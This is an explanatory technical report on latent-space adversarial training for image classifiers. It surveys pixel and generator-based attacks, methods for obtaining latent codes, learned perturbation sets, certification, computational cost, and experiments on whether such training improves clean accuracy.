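# Adversarial training in the latent space of generative models

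## What is a latent-space attack, and why train against one?

Latent-space adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "truck". The method uses a second network, a generator, which turns a short list of numbers (the latent code) into a picture. A latent-space attack takes the code of an existing image, shifts it slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and runs the generator on the result. Training then adjusts the classifier to give these altered pictures their correct labels. The founding experiments, from 2017 to 2021, build on an older technique in which the attacker changes the pixels directly.

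### Adversarial examples and pixel attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a change too faint for people to notice. This worked for every network and every image they tried. They named the altered images adversarial examples. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, classified a set of photographs correctly but labelled them all as ostriches after such changes. Random noise does far less harm. In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier still got about half of them right under noise that left them hardly readable, but got none right after faint adversarial changes. The harm depends on the direction of the change, and an attacker finds harmful directions by optimisation.

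An attack also needs a size limit, because a large enough change could replace the animal in an image with a different one and so change the right answer. The limit is usually set on the change's Lp norm, which measures its size across all the pixel values. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any value, the L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The Lp ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all images that differ from it by at most ε in the chosen norm. A common choice for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is an L∞ radius of 4/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to four of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

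To search the ball, attackers use the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast method that computes how the loss responds to each pixel value and then moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, takes many smaller steps:

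$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step leaves it. PGD-50 takes fifty such steps.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that other attacks using the same gradient information would rarely do much better. Researchers who want a stricter check now often use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

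Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+d),\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the perturbation $d$ that raises the loss most for a given image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss over the data, $\mathbb{E}$, on the attacked images. In practice the two alternate, with a new attack on each batch of images before each update. According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a ten-step attack makes training take about ten times as much computation. Adversarial training protects a classifier only partially. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of test images correctly under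 the strongest attack in their tests.

### Generators and the images they can reach

A latent attack uses a generator's outputs in place of the ball of pixel changes, so much depends on the choice of generator. One property that matters throughout this report is whether any latent code reproduces a given real photograph exactly.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder takes an image and returns a probability distribution over codes, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The same encoder handles every image in the dataset, so finding a code takes a single pass through the network. The decoded image usually resembles the original but doesn't match it pixel for pixel.

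A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator is trained to produce images that the second network mistakes for real. A standard GAN has no encoder, so finding the code of a real photograph requires a search, which starts from some code and adjusts it to bring the generated image as close to the photograph as it can. This search, called inversion, normally leaves some difference between the two images.

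*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, a GAN whose generator consists of two networks. An eight-layer mapping network converts the random code $z$ into an intermediate code $w$, which controls every layer of the second network, the one that generates the image. Work on latent attacks often shifts $w$ and treats the second network alone as the generator, because that part is easier to invert. An attacker can also give each layer its own copy of $w$ and vary the copies separately. *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models* (2021) notes that this extended code reproduces given images with less error.

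Normalizing flows are the exception because a flow is a chain of invertible transformations, so running it backwards gives the exact code of any image, up to rounding error. The drawback is that the code contains as many numbers as the image, so it provides no compression.

Latent-space attacks use a generator because of the manifold hypothesis. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and almost every combination of values gives static. The hypothesis is that realistic images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the manifold, and that moving along it changes things like pose, lighting or shape. Nobody has an exact mathematical description of this surface for natural photographs, so researchers substitute the learned manifold, which is the set of all images that a given generator can produce. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Dual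 Manifold Adversarial Robustness* that they use the word loosely, since this set may not meet the mathematical definition of a manifold.

An image is on-manifold if the generator can produce it and off-manifold if it cannot. (This distinction doesn't literally apply to a flow, where every image has a code and only the size of the shift limits the attack.) A code of $k$ numbers can produce a surface of at most $k$ dimensions. A small shift $v$ in the code changes the image by roughly $J_G v$, where the matrix $J_G$ gives the sensitivity of each pixel value to each entry of the code. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes this geometry for a related attack that extracts private training data. A latent perturbation can therefore move the image in at most $k$ independent directions, out of perhaps 150,000. A pixel perturbation can use all of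 these directions, nearly all of which lead off the surface.

There is some direct evidence that pixel attacks move images off the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset of letters from known fonts and transformations, so they knew the true manifold. When they searched it for the point nearest each pixel-based adversarial example, they almost always got the original test image back, which means the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold. A cruder test on real handwritten characters gave a similar result. These are very simple images, though, and for photographs the claim depends on approximations of the manifold.

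### The two objectives side by side

The pixel attack and the latent attack solve similar problems:

$$\text{pixel:}\quad \max_{\|d\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+d),\, y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{latent:}\quad \max_{\|v\| \le \eta} L\big(f(G(z+v)),\, y\big)$$

In both attacks, $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss. The pixel attack adds a perturbation $d$ of size at most ε to the image $x$. The latent attack adds a perturbation $v$ of size at most η to $z$, the code found for $x$, and passes the sum through the generator $G$, so the classifier receives a newly generated image. Even when $v = 0$, that image is $G(z)$, the generator's reconstruction of $x$, which for a VAE or a GAN already differs somewhat from $x$.

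Because $G$ is a neural network, the attacker can compute how the loss responds to each number in the code and run PGD on the code. Lin and colleagues call this OM-PGD, for "on-manifold". The resulting changes look different from pixel noise. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, latent attacks removed the tail of a handwritten "8" or the collar of a pullover.

The two limits ε and η are not comparable. Lin and colleagues used an L∞ radius of 4/255 for pixels and 0.02 for StyleGAN's intermediate code, but we can't tell which attack is stronger by comparing these numbers. The visual effect of η also varies between generators, so the same shift may barely alter one generator's picture but transform another's. As a result, a shift of the code can be large enough to turn a "5" into a real "6", which makes the label $y$ wrong. Small pixel perturbations mostly avoid this problem.

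Putting the latent maximum inside the training formula, in place of the pixel maximum, gives on-manifold adversarial training (OM-AT):

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i} \max_{\|v\| \le \eta} L\big(f_\theta(G(z_i+v)),\, y_i\big)$$

The sum runs over the training images, each with its code $z_i$ and label $y_i$. Training updates only the classifier's parameters, not the generator's.

Two other techniques resemble latent-space training in name or in their parts. Defense-GAN and related methods replace each incoming image at test time with the nearest picture the generator can produce, whereas latent-space training changes the classifier and leaves test images untouched. Other work perturbs the hidden activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its answer, which requires no generator. Szegedy and colleagues already trained on perturbed layer outputs in 2013. Some papers,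 including *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), define "latent-space attacks" as attacks on a network's internal representations.

### Why pixel training alone left people dissatisfied

Pixel-based adversarial training works well enough to be the standard defence, but it has two drawbacks that the latent version was meant to reduce. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) shows both. It trained classifiers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against L∞ attacks of increasing radius, then also tested them on other attacks, including adversarial fog, snow and elastic warping. Its robustness score compares a classifier's accuracy under an attack with the accuracy that training against that attack can reach. A score of 100 means the two are equal.

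| L∞ training radius (steps out of 255) | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against L∞ | Score against L2 | Mean score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

The first drawback is lower clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images that the classifier gets right. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, it falls by about 3 points at radius 4 and by 16 at radius 32. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, and still found average gaps of 3.5 to 17.5 points across four benchmark settings, or 4.0 to 14.0 with exact architecture matches only. These gaps also reflect differences in training recipe and data, because the ordinary models' accuracies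 come from other publications. Kang and colleagues' comparison is less affected by such differences.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites two well-known explanations. One is that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict for some data distributions. The other is that classifiers rely on features that predict the label well but are sensitive to small perturbations. Stutz and colleagues doubted that the conflict is inherent. They argued that pixel attacks leave the manifold, so the classifier has to learn noise-like patterns on top of its actual task. If they are right, training on perturbations that stay on the manifold should not reduce accuracy in the same way. It might even improve accuracy, since a hard but realistic image is a useful training example.

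The second drawback is that the protection is narrow. Moderate L∞ training does help against attacks it never used, tripling the mean score on the six others from 14.0 to 42.3. But raising the radius from 4 to 32 improves the score against L∞ while the scores against all the other attacks get worse. *Generalist++* (2025) likewise lists as an open problem of adversarial training that robustness drops sharply when the test norm differs from the training norm. A real attacker has no reason to keep to the norm the defender chose. Latent codes tend to capture the content of an image in compressed form, so Lin and colleagues hoped that training on them might lead the classifier to use more robust features.

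If training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation it uses, a classifier trained only on latent perturbations may have little defence against pixel noise. Dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT) therefore adds the pixel loss to the latent loss.

### A short history

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) first proposed training a classifier against attacks found in a generator's code space. Its original version dates from December 2017. In 2018, Stutz and colleagues attacked classifiers by shifting the code of a given training image, using characters, clothing and small face images. In 2020, Lin and colleagues used StyleGAN to work with more varied photographs and introduced DMAT. Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, have since taken over much of image generation, and latent attacks now use them too. *Breaking Latent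 Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) optimised the starting noise of Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, and trained detectors of AI-generated images on the results. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses only that model's VAE. It encodes a photograph, optimises the code against a stand-in classifier, and decodes the result to fool other classifiers.

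## How does the training find the worst latent code without changing the true label?

Each latent attack produces a new image, and the classifier learns to give that image the original label. The search therefore has to stay among images for which that label is still correct. Whether it stays there depends on where the latent code comes from and how far the search is allowed to move it.

### One training step

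Published versions of the method differ in detail but share this loop, in which K is the number of attack steps and α is their size:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    z  <- latent code of x
    v  <- 0, or a random point in the allowed set
    repeat K times:
        g <- gradient of L(f(G(z + v)), y) with respect to v
        v <- v + α · g / ‖g‖        (for an L∞ limit: v + α · sign(g))
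        v <- nearest point to v in the allowed set
    x' <- G(z + v)
    adjust the classifier's parameters to lower L(f(x'), y)
```

The gradient comes from the chain rule. The program works out how the loss responds to each pixel value and then carries that information back through the generator:

$$\nabla_v L = J_G^{\top}\,\nabla_x L$$

Multiplying by the transpose of $J_G$ removes any part of the pixel gradient that is perpendicular to the learned manifold, which often leaves little. Stutz and colleagues argue that if a well-trained classifier's loss is nearly constant along the manifold, its pixel gradient must be nearly perpendicular to it. This fits their finding that latent adversarial examples were much harder to obtain than pixel ones. Because the remaining gradient can be tiny, there is good reason to divide it by its length or keep only its sign, either of which gives a full-sized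 step.

Lin and colleagues trained some classifiers with a single latent step and others with five. Stutz and colleagues took 40 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, at a rate of 0.005. Adam usually changes each number in the code by no more than about its rate per step, so 40 steps cover roughly 0.2. Their radius was 0.3, so the search usually needed a random starting point away from the centre to reach the edge. They also trained on half clean and half attacked images instead of attacked images only. Stopping each search at the first misclassified image made little difference to the latent version.

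### Getting a latent code

The loop starts from a latent code for the training image, and there are three ways to get this code. A fourth approach doesn't use the training image.

| Source of the code | Cost | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Training the encoder, then one pass per image | The reconstruction differs from the image |
| Inversion by optimisation | A separate search for every image | A difference remains, depending on the image and the generator |
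| Exact inverse of a flow | One pass per image | Rounding error only |
| Random sampling | Almost nothing | No reconstruction error, but also no real image and no label |

Stutz and colleagues used a VAE-GAN, which trains a VAE's encoder and decoder together with the second network of a GAN to make the decoded images more realistic. An encoder can also be added to a finished GAN, as Wang, Nepal and colleagues did in *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation* (2021). Their training alternates between two tasks. In one, the generator turns a random code into an image and the encoder has to recover the code. In the other, the encoder turns a photograph into a code and the generator has to reproduce the photograph, judged on both its pixels and the features an image-recognition network computes from it. Afterwards they freeze the encoder and adjust the generator slightly towards the photographs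 they care about.

One code often can't capture the details of a photograph, so Wang and colleagues use several codes per image and merge them at an intermediate layer of the generator, with a learned weight for each channel. The extra codes improve the reconstruction but also give an attacker more numbers to change.

**Optimisation.** Lin and colleagues used no encoder. For each image $x$ they searched for the intermediate StyleGAN code $w$ that solves

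$$\min_w\; \mathrm{LPIPS}(G(w), x) + \|G(w)-x\|_1$$

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the features that a neural network computes from two images, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. The L1 term penalises pixel differences directly. Lin and colleagues ran this search for 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images. At 500 steps per image, for example, that would be about 38 million passes through the generator. The codes can be stored, so the search only needs to be run once unless the training images change. They then trained on the reconstructions instead of the photographs. This removes inversion error from training, but the error matters again when the classifier labels real photographs.

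**Flows.** Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, avoided the error altogether with Glow, a normalizing flow for images. Its main building block, the coupling layer, splits its input into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

$$y_1 = x_1,\qquad y_2 = x_2 \odot \exp(s(x_1)) + t(x_1)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The functions $s$ and $t$ can be neural networks of any complexity, because undoing the layer never requires inverting them. As $y_1$ equals $x_1$, the program can compute $s$ and $t$ again, subtract $t$ and divide by $\exp(s)$. Other layers mix the channels, so that every part of the image changes eventually.

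A fast inverse also allows training schemes that would be impractical if each code had to be found by optimisation. In *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021) blend pairs of training images at every step and use Glow to compute the latent code of each blend in one pass.

Lau and colleagues also tested how inexact latent codes affect the trained classifier. On CIFAR-10 they trained two classifiers on attacks that combine a latent and a pixel perturbation, one using a GAN as the generator and the other using Glow. The Glow version was more accurate on clean images (82.8% against 76.4%) and under a 20-step pixel attack (53.2% against 47.0%), but less accurate under an unseen L2 attack (22.7% against 26.1%). They attribute Glow's advantage to its exact codes. That is plausible, but changing the generator also changed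 the length of the code and how a perturbation of a given radius affects the image, so inversion error may not explain the whole gap.

**Sampling.** Jalal and colleagues searched for a pair of codes instead of starting from a training image:

$$\max_{z,\,z'}\; L\big(f(G(z)),\, f(G(z'))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G(z)-G(z')\| \le \eta$$

The attack searches for two generated images that are close to each other but make the classifier's outputs as different as possible. Neither image needs to be in the training set, so no inversion is necessary, and the search can reach parts of the manifold without training examples. The search also needs no label, because training only pushes the classifier to treat the two images alike. Jalal and colleagues point out that the same search over pairs of pixel images would be pointless, because nearly all combinations of pixels are meaningless. But a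 classifier that gives both generated images the same wrong label satisfies this training term, so the correct labels have to come from ordinary training examples.

### Choosing how far the code may move

The simplest allowed sets are an L∞ box and an L2 ball around the code. For a box, the projection step clips each entry of the shift to between −η and η. For a ball, it shrinks any shift longer than η to length η. The two differ more as codes get longer, because the corners of a box lie at distance $\eta\sqrt{k}$ from its centre, where $k$ is the number of entries. StyleGAN's intermediate code has 512 entries, so Lin and colleagues' box of radius 0.02 allows shifts of length up to 0.45. In the 3,072-entry code of a flow on CIFAR-10, a box of the same radius allows shifts of length up to 1.1.

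A second limit can come from the prior, the distribution of codes that the generator learned to decode. For a VAE this is usually a standard normal distribution, and codes far from its centre tend to give poor images because the decoder saw few of them in training. Stutz and colleagues used ten-number codes and kept each number between −2 and 2, which covers about 95% of draws from a standard normal, in addition to limiting the shift to 0.3. The prior limit keeps images realistic but not necessarily similar to the original.

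Jalal and colleagues apply the limit to the images instead, so the radius means the same thing for every generator. However, the projection then requires finding the nearest code whose image satisfies the limit, and there is usually no simple formula for this. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much the content has changed. A slight rotation changes many of a letter's pixels by a lot, but it is still the same letter. In their experiments, Stutz and colleagues found that latent adversarial examples usually differed more from the original in pixel values than pixel-based ones did, yet still looked close to it. They concluded that a norm on the code is the more meaningful limit.

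With a flow, a limit on the code is automatically a limit on the image. Lau and colleagues show this in a short lemma. Every image $x'$ has exactly one code, so

$$\|v\| \le \eta \iff \|G^{-1}(x') - G^{-1}(x)\| \le \eta$$

and the right-hand side is a distance between two images, measured on their codes. This makes latent training with a flow a special case of training against a "neural perceptual" distance, one that compares images by a network's internal description of them. The lemma doesn't show that this particular distance agrees with human perception, which is a matter for experiments.

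### Learning the allowed set from pairs of images

All of these limits come from the researcher's judgement about how much change is acceptable. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed to learn the set from examples instead. Their data are pairs $(x, \tilde{x})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is a changed version of $x$, such as the same photograph in fog or the same room under a different lamp. The generator $g$ receives the original image as well as a code, and the code describes only the change:

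$$S(x) = \{\,g(z,x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon\,\}$$

The network takes the original image as an input, so it doesn't need inversion. According to Wong and Kolter, it also avoids the blurriness typical of VAEs because it models only the change to the image.

**The conditional VAE.** The generator is the decoder of a conditional VAE, which consists of three networks. The encoder takes both images of a pair and returns a normal distribution over codes. The prior network takes only the original and returns another normal distribution, with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The decoder takes a code and the original and produces the changed image. Training maximises

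$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,\tilde{x})}\big[\log p(\tilde{x}\,|\,z,x)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,\tilde{x})\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z|x)$ the prior network's. The first term rewards accurate reproduction of the changed image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are, so it penalises codes that the prior network would consider unlikely for that original. After training, the allowed set consists of all codes $z = u\cdot\sigma(x)+\mu(x)$ with $\|u\|_2 \le \epsilon$. An attack or a defence designed for ordinary L2 balls can then run on $u$ unchanged.

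A good set meets two conditions. It has the *necessary subset* property, with error δ, if for each real pair it contains an image within distance δ of the real changed image $\tilde{x}$. This property matters for attacks, because a set that leaves out real changes would give a false sense of security. The *sufficient likelihood* property requires that codes drawn at random from the allowed region give $\tilde{x}$ a high enough probability. It matters when the defender trains on random samples from the set.

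Wong and Kolter prove that training a conditional VAE well gives both properties. Let $E$ be the bound that training achieves on the average squared reconstruction error, and let $K_i$ bound the KL divergence in each dimension of the code. Let $r$ be the radius that contains a share $1-\alpha$ of a standard normal distribution. Then some code within

$$\epsilon = Br + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}$$

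reproduces the changed image with squared error at most $E/(1-\alpha)$, where $B$ is a constant that depends on the $K_i$. The proof has two steps. If the error is low on average over the encoder's distribution, it can't be high everywhere near the centre, so at least one good code lies within radius $r$ of the encoder's mean. A small KL divergence then means that this code is also close to the prior network's mean. For the second property, the average error over the allowed region is at most $H \cdot E/(1-\alpha)$, but $H$ grows exponentially with the $K_i$ and $r$, so this guarantee is much weaker.

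Both theorems show that the set contains the right images, but neither limits how bad the other images in it can be. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that is zero except for a spike of height $a$ and width $2/a^2$. As $a$ grows, the average error goes to zero while the worst error goes to infinity. Even with a well-trained conditional VAE, the set could therefore contain images whose label has changed, and an attacker looks for exactly such spikes in the error.

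They set the radius ε to the largest distance between the encoder's mean and the prior network's mean, measured in units of $\sigma(x)$, over all pairs in a validation set. This favors a larger set, which they considered safer for attacks because a set that is too small would leave out changes that the classifier will encounter.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 with 12 artificial corruptions (blurs, weather effects and digital distortions) at the highest severity, which gave 600,000 corrupted training images. The resulting radius was 28. During training, the attack took seven steps over the full set. In the tests, it took 50 steps at radii that cover 25%, 50% and 75% of the codes of real corruptions. The table gives accuracies in percent.

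| Training method | Clean | Corrupted | Three corruptions not in training | Attack, radius 2.7 | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| On worst cases from the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
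| L∞ pixel attacks | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

Training on worst cases lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points compared with ordinary training, and raised accuracy on corrupted images by 23 points. At radius 3.9, the classifier reached 66.1% accuracy under attack, against 37.2% for one trained directly on the corrupted images. (The text of the paper gives 17.8% for direct training, but that is the result at radius 10.2.) The attack results favour the two methods that trained on the learned set, because the attacker searches the same set. Wong and Kolter say that pixel-trained classifiers should be expected to do worse under this attack. The results on real corruptions are stronger evidence, since those images don't come from the learned generator.

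In a second experiment, they learned lighting changes from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. Under the strongest lighting attack, accuracy was 14.9% for a network trained under fixed lighting, 27.1% after training on the differently lit photographs, and 35.4% after training on worst cases. On ordinary lighting changes, however, accuracy was higher after training on the photographs (45.2%) than after training on worst cases (41.7%).

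**Certification.** Surviving an attack doesn't prove that no better attack exists. Randomized smoothing can give such a guarantee, with high probability. It adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the code, classifies many of the resulting images and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least $p > 0.5$ under the noise, no shift of the code shorter than

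$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Wong and Kolter drew 10,000 samples for each test image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. On CIFAR-10, noise of 1.22 certified 66.1% of images at radius 2.7 and 15.3% at radius 3.9, with a clean accuracy of 94.0%. Noise of 3.19 certified 39.4% at radius 3.9, but clean accuracy fell to 86.7%. No setting certified any image at radius 10.2. In the lighting task, the method certified 12.4% of pixels at the median radius. These guarantees hold for the images that the learned generator can produce, and real fog or lamplight may differ from its version.

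The approach needs pairs of original and changed images, so it only works for changes that someone can photograph or simulate. One changed version per image may be enough, though. In a test with rotated, scaled and shifted digits, a set learned from one version of each digit captured the real changes about as well as a set learned from unlimited versions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes a related method in which generative models learn a natural factor of variation from the data instead of creating artificial disturbances.

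### Why a latent radius has no fixed visual meaning

The scale of a latent code is arbitrary. The generators $G(z)$ and $G'(z) = G(10z)$ produce the same images, but a shift of 0.02 in the code of $G'$ has the same effect as a shift of 0.2 in the code of $G$. Published radii range from 0.02 for StyleGAN's intermediate code to 28 for Wong and Kolter's corruptions.

The same radius can also allow different changes to the image within one generator, because the sensitivity matrix $J_G$ varies between codes and its effect depends on the direction. The radius might cover a barely visible change of stroke width for one digit and a change of shape for another.

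In Wong and Kolter's set, different corruptions lie at different distances from the centre of the latent space, so measuring which corruptions fall within a radius gives that radius a meaning. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression in the data, but leaves out frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. Their small certified radii can therefore be interpreted concretely. These measurements required labelled examples of every corruption, which a generator trained on plain photographs doesn't provide.

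### Keeping the true label

Stutz and colleagues define a valid latent adversarial example as an image $\tilde{x}$ that the classifier gets wrong although the original label $y$ is still the most probable one:

$$f(\tilde{x}) \ne y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y\,|\,\tilde{x}) > p(y'\,|\,\tilde{x})\ \text{ for all } y' \ne y$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of the data, which nobody knows for real photographs, so a program can't check the condition directly.

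Invalid examples do more harm than ordinary label noise because the attack selects for them. Suppose the allowed set around a "5" contains some clear "6"s. A good classifier gives these a low probability of being a "5", so its loss under the label "5" is high and the search moves towards them. Training on them then trains the classifier to label them "5". The better the classifier is, the larger the share of remaining high-loss images whose true label has changed.

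A flow gives each image an exact code, so the search starts from the real image. Yüksel and colleagues present this exactness as a way to guarantee that small latent shifts keep the label, but it doesn't determine how far away the nearest image of another class is. A flow therefore needs a suitable search radius as much as any other generator does.

One way to preserve the label is to train a separate generator for each class. Stutz and colleagues did this with VAE-GANs, so that a shifted code for a "5" should still decode to a "5". When they used one generator for all classes, some attacks crossed into other classes even after they had cut the radius from 0.3 to 0.1, and accuracy on ordinary test images fell slightly below that of normal training. Separate generators require enough images of every class, and their number grows with the number of classes. The label can also still change if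 a generator has not learned its class well.

Another approach is to move the code only in directions unrelated to the label. Wang and colleagues look for directions in a GAN's latent space that correspond to single attributes, such as lighting or head pose, and project every attack step back onto the ones that don't matter for the task. Style mixing, which exchanges only some of a generator's layer codes, relies on a similar separation. Which attributes are irrelevant depends on the task: hairstyle shouldn't matter when identifying a person, but it is the label when classifying hairstyles. Wang and colleagues formally define a transformation as natural if the classifier's prediction stays the same, but the images they add to the training set are those on which the prediction changes, so in practice the choice of directions has to keep the true label unchanged.

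If the harmless changes are known in advance, no generator is necessary. Stutz and colleagues also ran the worst-case search over six numbers that describe how to shift, shear, scale and rotate an image. A person can look at the extreme settings and judge whether the label is still correct, which is much harder with the 512 numbers of a StyleGAN code. However, the classifier learns nothing about other kinds of changes.

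Some methods, including generative adversarial training (GAT), limit the number of attack steps instead of the distance. This still limits the distance implicitly, because K sign steps of size α can move each coordinate by at most Kα. The scale of the step size is therefore as arbitrary as that of a radius. A cap on steps does stop the search from always going to the edge of a large set, but it doesn't detect whether the label has changed.

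The most direct way to measure how often the label changes is to show the generated images to people who don't know the intended label and ask them what they see, as GAT did. If the label changes too often, the defender can reduce the radius. This check is too slow to run inside the training loop, and its result applies only to the classifier that the attack targeted, because a different classifier leads the search to different images. Many papers provide weaker evidence. For example, Wong and Kolter, as well as Lau and colleagues, print example attacks that still look reasonable, which shows that valid examples exist but not how common invalid ones are.

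### What the search costs

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through both the generator and the classifier. Let $C_f$ and $C_G$ be the cost of one forward and backward pass through the classifier and the generator. A training step with K attack steps then costs about

$$\text{pixel:}\quad (K+1)\,C_f \qquad\qquad \text{latent:}\quad (K+1)\,C_f + K\,C_G$$

plus one forward pass through the generator to produce the final image. Ordinary training costs $C_f$. If the generator is as expensive as the classifier, five attack steps make pixel training about 6 times as expensive as ordinary training and latent training about 11 times. DMAT runs both searches on every batch and updates the classifier on both results, which comes to about 17 times. A large generator in front of a small classifier makes the latent search far more expensive than this.

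The generator also needs training, and with a GAN, the defender may have to find a latent code for every image. For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter's conditional VAE took 22 hours to train on a single consumer graphics card, and the adversarial training took another 28 hours. In the lighting task, the generator took 16 hours to train on a professional card and the classifier took 12. A defender can train a generator once and reuse it for many classifiers on the same data. Lau and colleagues call the extra generator the common drawback of these methods, and suggest using an invertible classifier, so that its own features could serve as the latent code.

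## Does latent-space training improve accuracy on ordinary images?

Stutz and colleagues expected latent-space training to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Their experiments support this for simple images, but the gain shrinks as the images get harder to generate. On CIFAR-10, Yüksel and colleagues later found that accuracy rose by 1.4 points with a flow and fell by one point with a VAE-GAN.

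### Four claims on four datasets

A poor result from latent training could come from the method or the generator. To separate the two, Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, the letter dataset mentioned earlier. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each one in 112 random ways, with rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction. The letter, font and six transformation numbers completely determine each image. The program that draws the letters is differentiable, so it works as a perfect generator, and an attack that stays on the true manifold searches over the six numbers.

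They then tested datasets whose true manifold is unknown: the handwritten digits of EMNIST, the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, and the celebrity photographs of CelebA, which they shrank to 56 by 48 pixels and sorted into male and female. They trained one VAE-GAN per class for each of these datasets and for FONTS, where the learned manifold can be compared with the true one.

The classifiers were small convolutional networks trained on 250 to 40,000 images, and each result is an average over five networks trained on the same number of images. Latent robustness was measured by attacking 2,500 test images with a latent radius of 0.3 and recording the success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack caused the network to misclassify.

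They drew four conclusions:

1. Pixel attacks leave the manifold.
2. Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold.
3. Robustness to on-manifold attacks "is essentially generalization", that is, accuracy on new images from the same source.
4. Robustness to pixel attacks and accuracy don't necessarily conflict.

The evidence for the last conclusion is that more training data reduced the test error but barely changed the success rate of pixel attacks, except for classifiers trained on such attacks. This evidence is limited because pixel attacks on one type of network, the multilayer perceptron, succeeded almost every time regardless of test error, so there was hardly any robustness for better accuracy to reduce. A result on FONTS is more informative: a larger network trained on pixel attacks matched the accuracy of normal training when it had 1.5 to 2 times as many images. This suggests that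 at least part of the usual accuracy loss comes from a harder learning problem, which more data can solve.

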